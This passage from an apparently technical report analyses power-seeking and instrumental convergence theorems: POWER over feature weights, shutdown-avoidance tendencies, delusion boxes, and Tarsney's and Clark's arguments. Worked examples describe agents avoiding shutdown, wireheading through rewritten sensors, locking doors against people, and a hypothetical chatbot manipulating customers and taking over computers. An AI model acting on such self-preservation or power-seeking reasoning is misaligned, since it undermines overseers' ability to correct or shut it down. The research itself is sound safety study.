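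Step 3 also needs a condition that Krakovna and Kramar don't state. A goal fits the training only if the agent's actions were better than the alternatives, and an action the agent never tried may lead to an unseen state. If the swap gives that state the high reward that shutdown had, the untried action may become better than the one the agent took, and the swapped goal would no longer fit the training (own observation).

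### Features that carry over

Step 3 assumes that the rewards of unseen states can vary freely. This can be wrong if the goal is a weighted sum of features, because an unseen state may have features that the agent already met in training.

Krakovna and Kramar illustrate the difference between new states and new features with the video game CoinRun. An agent was trained on levels where a coin always lay at the end. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. All the test states were new, but the coin and the end of the level had both appeared in training.

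Each goal here gives one weight to the coin and one to the end. In training the agent got both or neither, so its behaviour shows only that the two weights add up to more than 0. Swapping the weights doesn't change their sum, so every compatible goal that puts more weight on the end has a compatible counterpart that puts more weight on the coin. A uniform draw from the compatible goals would make the two kinds equally likely. Since the agents in the experiment ran to the end, something in the training must have favoured that goal for reasons other than its fit with the rewards (own derivation).

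Now suppose the agent in a new level can settle at the coin, at the end or in a shutdown state. If each state has its own reward, the tendency to avoid shutdown has strength 2. With features, there are at least three possibilities (own derivations):

- Shutdown has none of the agent's features and is worth 0. At least one of the two weights must be positive, so every compatible goal makes the agent avoid shutdown.
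- Shutdown has a new feature with a weight of its own. Whenever shutdown is best, this weight is the highest of the three. Swapping it with the coin's weight or the end's raises the sum of those two, so the swapped goal still fits the training and the strength is 2.
- In training, the agent also learned to stop on request, and preferred stopping to reaching either the coin or the end alone. If shutdown in the new level has the same feature, its weight is the highest in every compatible goal, and the agent always chooses shutdown.

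In the third case, the count over states would still give odds of 2 to 1 against shutdown, because the agent has never visited this shutdown state. Features shared with training can therefore fix values that the published proof needs to vary, which can strengthen the tendency or reverse it. The effect depends partly on whether the agent treats the new shutdown as another case of stopping on request, and its behaviour in training doesn't reveal this.

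To check in general whether two features can be swapped, let d be the feature total of what the agent did minus that of an alternative, for each choice in training. The weights α are compatible with training if d · α is at least 0 for every d. If both features have an entry of 0 in every d, swapping them always keeps compatible weights compatible. Otherwise, the goals that favour shutdown must be checked to see whether their swapped versions still meet all the conditions. In the third case above, training gives a d with 1 for stopping and −1 for the coin, so swapping these two features reverses the requirement (own derivation).

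### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that there is some truth in instrumental convergence but that it may not predict much. In many situations, no option gives the agent more power than another, in any sense of power that would make it a convergent goal, so the general claim doesn't predict what the agent will do. The paper suggests that the claim is more predictive when agents have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

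Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, points out that Krakovna and Kramar's result is analytic, not experimental. The result replaces the assumption that the agent is optimal with the assumption that it has learned some goal that fits its training. Clark's own argument does not rely on counting goals. If a goal takes time to achieve and people might override the agent, the agent benefits from a lower chance of being overridden, whatever the goal is. The argument assumes that the agent treats its goal as settled, sees no benefit in being corrected and maximises expected utility. An agent that is uncertain about its goal may do better to defer to people.

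This argument gives the direction of an incentive but not its size, and Clark concedes that it isn't a prediction. It also excludes goals that favour shutdown from the start, whereas Krakovna and Kramar include them and show that other goals outnumber them (own observation). Clark regards it as an open question whether the most advanced systems represent shutdown as a loss. The paper reports a pre-registered test of current systems, but it tests whether they can derive the argument from its premises, not which goals they have learned.

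Researchers could test the 2022 theory more directly by training the same network under all 24 orders of four item weights, with several runs for each, and counting the orders in which the trained agents usually leave the first room. This would test whether the training process is retargetable, without assuming anything about the agents' internal goals. Testing Turner's later reading would be harder, because researchers would first have to identify the features the agents plan with.

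## Whether more reachable features means more power

Even if researchers knew which features an agent plans with, they would still have to check whether most feature weights favour the choice with more reachable feature vectors, and whether that choice gives the agent more power in the ordinary sense of influence over the world and the people in it. The theorems support the first claim, but worries about AI usually concern the second. Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of instrumental convergence. Counting feature vectors falls further short of establishing that version if the extra vectors bring no power.

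Turner and colleagues already treat being optimal and gaining POWER as separate conclusions with separate conditions. They base POWER on a philosophical account of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and the goals they average over are rewards over states.

### POWER over feature weights

For a featurised reward, one can average over weights instead (own derivation):

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over α of [max F · α − feat(s) · α],

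where the maximum runs over the feature totals F available from s. If the agent has to leave s at once and then settles in a state with features x, the discount factors cancel. POWER is then the average, over weights, of the largest available x · α.

Suppose an agent must choose between a hotel with 100 rooms and a cabin with two. Once inside, it picks a room and stays there. Each building has a key in one room and nothing in the others. The table gives this report's own calculations of the POWER at each building's entrance, with every value or weight drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1.

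| What the reward may be | Hotel, 100 rooms | Cabin, 2 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| a separate value for each room | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| a weight per key | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the reward is a weight per key, the agent takes the key when the weight is positive and chooses an empty room otherwise. The weight is positive half the time and then averages 1/2, so POWER is 1/4 in both buildings. The hotel's 99 empty rooms give it no advantage because they all have the same features. If the cabin had a third room with a sword in it, its POWER would rise to 0.42, exceeding the hotel's.

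If the distribution of weights is symmetric in the features, a state has at least as much POWER as another when its settling options include a copy of the other's (own derivation). This is because relabelling features leaves the average unchanged, and extra options can't lower a maximum. But having n copies doesn't mean having n times the POWER. In Montezuma's Revenge, if the agent finishes with one item or nothing, the tendency to leave the first room has strength 3, but leaving only raises POWER from 0.25 to 0.53 (own arithmetic).

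POWER can even be higher for the option that is worse under most weights. Suppose one option offers three keys or nothing, and the other offers a choice of a sword, a torch, an amulet or nothing. With the same distribution of weights, the second option is strictly better 53 per cent of the time and the first 41 per cent. Yet the first has POWER 0.75 and the second 0.53, because the weight on keys is multiplied by three (own arithmetic). The ranking also depends on units, since counting keys in threes and redrawing the weights from the same distribution would lower the first option's POWER to 0.25.

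Turner and colleagues explain the general difference by saying that optimality probability reflects something like the median goal, while POWER reflects the mean. In their example of going north or north-east, the difference has a second cause. Going north leads to three places to settle, and going north-east leads to two of the same three by a shorter route. Going north is therefore a detour unless the best place is the one reachable only by going north, which happens a third of the time.

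A feature vector can also be reachable in theory but not in practice. Everyone has an available policy that buys the winning lottery ticket, but few would call this the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, which replaces the best policy with the best one the agent knows about. In their example, one state leads to two outcomes that are easy to find. Another leads to three, but two of them require one particular action out of 10^(10^10). The second state has more POWER for an agent that knows the environment, while the first has more for an agent that has to learn by trial and error. Counts of reachable features likewise need to be limited to those the agent knows how to reach.

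### When the features do not register shutdown

POWER over feature weights measures control over whatever the features record. Suppose a robot's reward depends only on what is in a chest, and the chest locks for good once it holds an item. After that, the robot can switch itself off or keep running. Both choices have the same feature total, so they have the same value under every weight and the same POWER. But only the running robot can still open doors, move furniture and get in people's way (own example).

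Features can also make shutdown look like a gain in power. Suppose the robot can put the key in the chest by hand, or shut itself down by spending its whole battery to start a crane, which then fetches a sword, a torch or an amulet, as the robot chose beforehand. Either way, it can leave the chest empty. The crane side contains three copies of the other side and has about twice the POWER, but a robot that chooses it gains control over the chest and gives up its influence over everything else (own example). The theorem correctly predicts that most weights favour the crane, but it is a mistake to interpret that choice as power-seeking.

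The problem lies in what the feature map leaves out, as with features that record only whether an agent is dead or alive. This doesn't make the robot safe in general. If a passer-by could empty the chest, a robot that cared about the contents might have a reason to stay on and guard it.

### Sensors the agent can set itself

One claim can most clearly hold without the other when the features are read from observations and the agent controls its own sensors. Ring and Orseau model this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) with a "delusion box". Observations from the environment pass through the box before they reach the agent, and at each step the agent can send the box a program that rewrites them. The agents are idealised planners based on AIXI.

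An agent that maximises a reward signal between 0 and 1 can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Ring and Orseau argue that it will do so once its credence that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not before, where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 1/2, that threshold is 2/3 (own arithmetic). An agent whose goal is a certain sequence of observations will use the box to fake the sequence if that is quicker than bringing it about. An agent that wants to predict its observations will use the box to give itself predictable ones. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, since it learns nothing from images it has programmed.

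Suppose a robot can work in a warehouse, where its last camera image will be one of 20, or shut itself in a cupboard with a delusion box that can show it any of 1,000 images, including those 20. If no two images have the same value, the cupboard is never worse than the warehouse, and it is better in 98 per cent of the possible orderings of the images by value. With values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the cupboard's POWER is 0.999 and the warehouse's is 0.952 (own arithmetic). Yet the robot in the cupboard cannot affect anything outside it.

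Empowerment also ranks the cupboard above the warehouse. Turner and colleagues note that in a discrete, deterministic world, empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of reachable sensor states. That is about 10 bits for the cupboard and about 4.3 for the warehouse (own arithmetic).

The separation holds only while nothing threatens the box. Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In the case they work out, the agent can still see outside the box, and the only alternative to its original program is a "simpleton" that always acts the same way and sets its reward to 0. The optimal reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its own code. Ring and Orseau suggest that an agent with a goal over observations could look for a safe place to use the box, which it might secure by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.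 They present these claims as statements with supporting arguments and reserve "theorem" for something more rigorous.

In the cupboard, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone switches the robot off and leaves it with a black image, one of the 1,000. If the robot can remove that risk by locking the door, without giving anything up, locking is strictly better in 999 of every 1,000 orderings (own arithmetic). So an agent whose reward depends only on its images can still have an incentive to gain some power over people, to protect its sensors.

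One proposed remedy is to define utility over the agent's model of the environment, as *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends. For featurised goals, the feature map would then apply to the state the agent infers, so a fake image of a key would not count as a key. This requires an accurate model that includes the delusion box, but the same page argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. For example, it may shoot itself because it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

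### A chatbot that produces strings of text

A critic who writes as ofer asked Turner whether POWER measures a property of the world or only of how someone chose to describe it. His example was a chatbot that acts as a salesperson, where the state is all the text written so far, including any messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window. Every state then has equally many continuations, and no two sequences of messages lead to the same state. If each state has an independent reward, POWER is the same in every state.

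Both accepted this but drew different conclusions. The critic thought that a sufficiently capable chatbot might increase its sales by finding a message that manipulates the customer, takes over computers and keeps anyone from interfering. The critic concluded that any analysis finding no incentive towards power in that setting must be missing something. Turner answered that nothing in this model can widen or narrow the chatbot's choice of messages. A particular reward function may well favour taking over the world, but instrumental convergence requires that most do, and most rewards over strings of text favour no particular kind of string.

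The critic then generalised the example by noting that adding a log of the agent's actions to the state of any environment turns the graph of states into a tree of this kind. He argued that it would be odd for a passive record to abolish instrumental convergence, and suggested giving simpler reward functions more weight. Turner replied that rewards which ignore the log keep their earlier tendencies, just as utilities that ignore actions still favour running in the button example. He expected that the goals people actually want to give agents would be structured, so power-seeking incentives would still appear in practice.

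They also disagreed about what this means for the choice of representation. *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* quotes the critic's view that POWER depends on arbitrary design choices unless one picks the reward distribution well. Turner argues in *MDPs are not subjective* that the agent's architecture fixes how it encodes states and actions, which makes the tendencies of optimal policies a matter of fact. If the agent's encoding had 5 googolplex versions of Pac-Man's death by the red ghost that a reward function could value differently, optimal policies would tend to have Pac-Man die at once. Turner regards the claim that the agent encodes death this way as testable and false.

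Goals defined over features avoid the critic's objection about the log. Suppose the customer either stays or leaves after the first message, and the chatbot then sends two more messages, choosing each time between two texts. Either way, there are four possible endings. If each ending has its own value between −1 and 1, POWER is 0.6 whether or not the customer stays. If instead the only feature is whether a sale takes place, which the chatbot can decide if the customer stays, POWER is 0.25 when the customer stays and 0 when the customer leaves. Adding an action log doesn't change either of these two figures, because the feature doesn't depend on the log (own arithmetic).

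However, the arbitrary choice that worried the critic is now in the features rather than the states. Turner's answer still works well when the goal is the designer's reward, since anyone can read the feature map in the code. It helps less when the agent has learned its goal, because the features are then unknown.

### When power doesn't rank the options

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of options and predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. On this approach, an agent has more power when it can bring about a larger set of lotteries over outcomes. "Larger" can mean, for example, that one set includes the other, or that it does so after outcomes are relabelled, but for many pairs of options neither is true.

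The proof uses a choice between two kinds of control. With four outcomes, the agent can either rule out one and leave the other three equally likely, or raise one to a probability of 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please assigns utility 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth. It prefers to rule out the bad outcome, which gives an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that is hard to please assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest. It prefers to raise the probability of the good outcome, which gives an expected utility of 1/2 rather than 1/3. Which option is more likely to be chosen therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common.

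This fully applies to featurised goals. Suppose the four outcomes are a key, a sword, a torch and an amulet, each with its own weight. All four orderings of the weights 1, 1, 1 and 0 favour ruling an item out, while all four orderings of 1, 0, 0 and 0 favour raising one. The two orbits favour opposite options, so there is no tendency. POWER is a number, so it always gives a ranking, but only after someone has supplied a distribution over weights. If the four weights are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, both options score exactly 0.6 (own arithmetic).

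Tarsney's positive results carry over less well to featurised goals. He shows that if one option's lotteries strictly include another's, an agent with random goals is strictly more likely to choose the larger set. The proof requires every region of possible utility functions to have positive probability. Featurised goals break this assumption whenever two outcomes share the same features. If an agent could choose any of 98 further empty rooms as well as either of the cabin's rooms, it would have strictly more power by inclusion, but no weight on keys would make it better off (own derivation).

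His exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser can do better, and coming close is nearly as good. The argument is less predictive in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet life. Absolute power also doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. If everyone in a group of friends would accept any pizza topping another suggests, each of them has absolute power over the order.

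For featurised goals, the exception holds without any permutations. An agent that can bring about every outcome can bring about the one its weights rank highest, whatever their signs and units and however small the plausible set. But it may gain nothing from this power. The robot with the locked chest, for example, gets the same value from ruling the world as from switching itself off. If the features are camera images, a delusion box that nobody can unplug gives a robot absolute power over everything its goal refers to, so a robot in a secure cupboard with such a box gains nothing more from the warehouse (own derivation).
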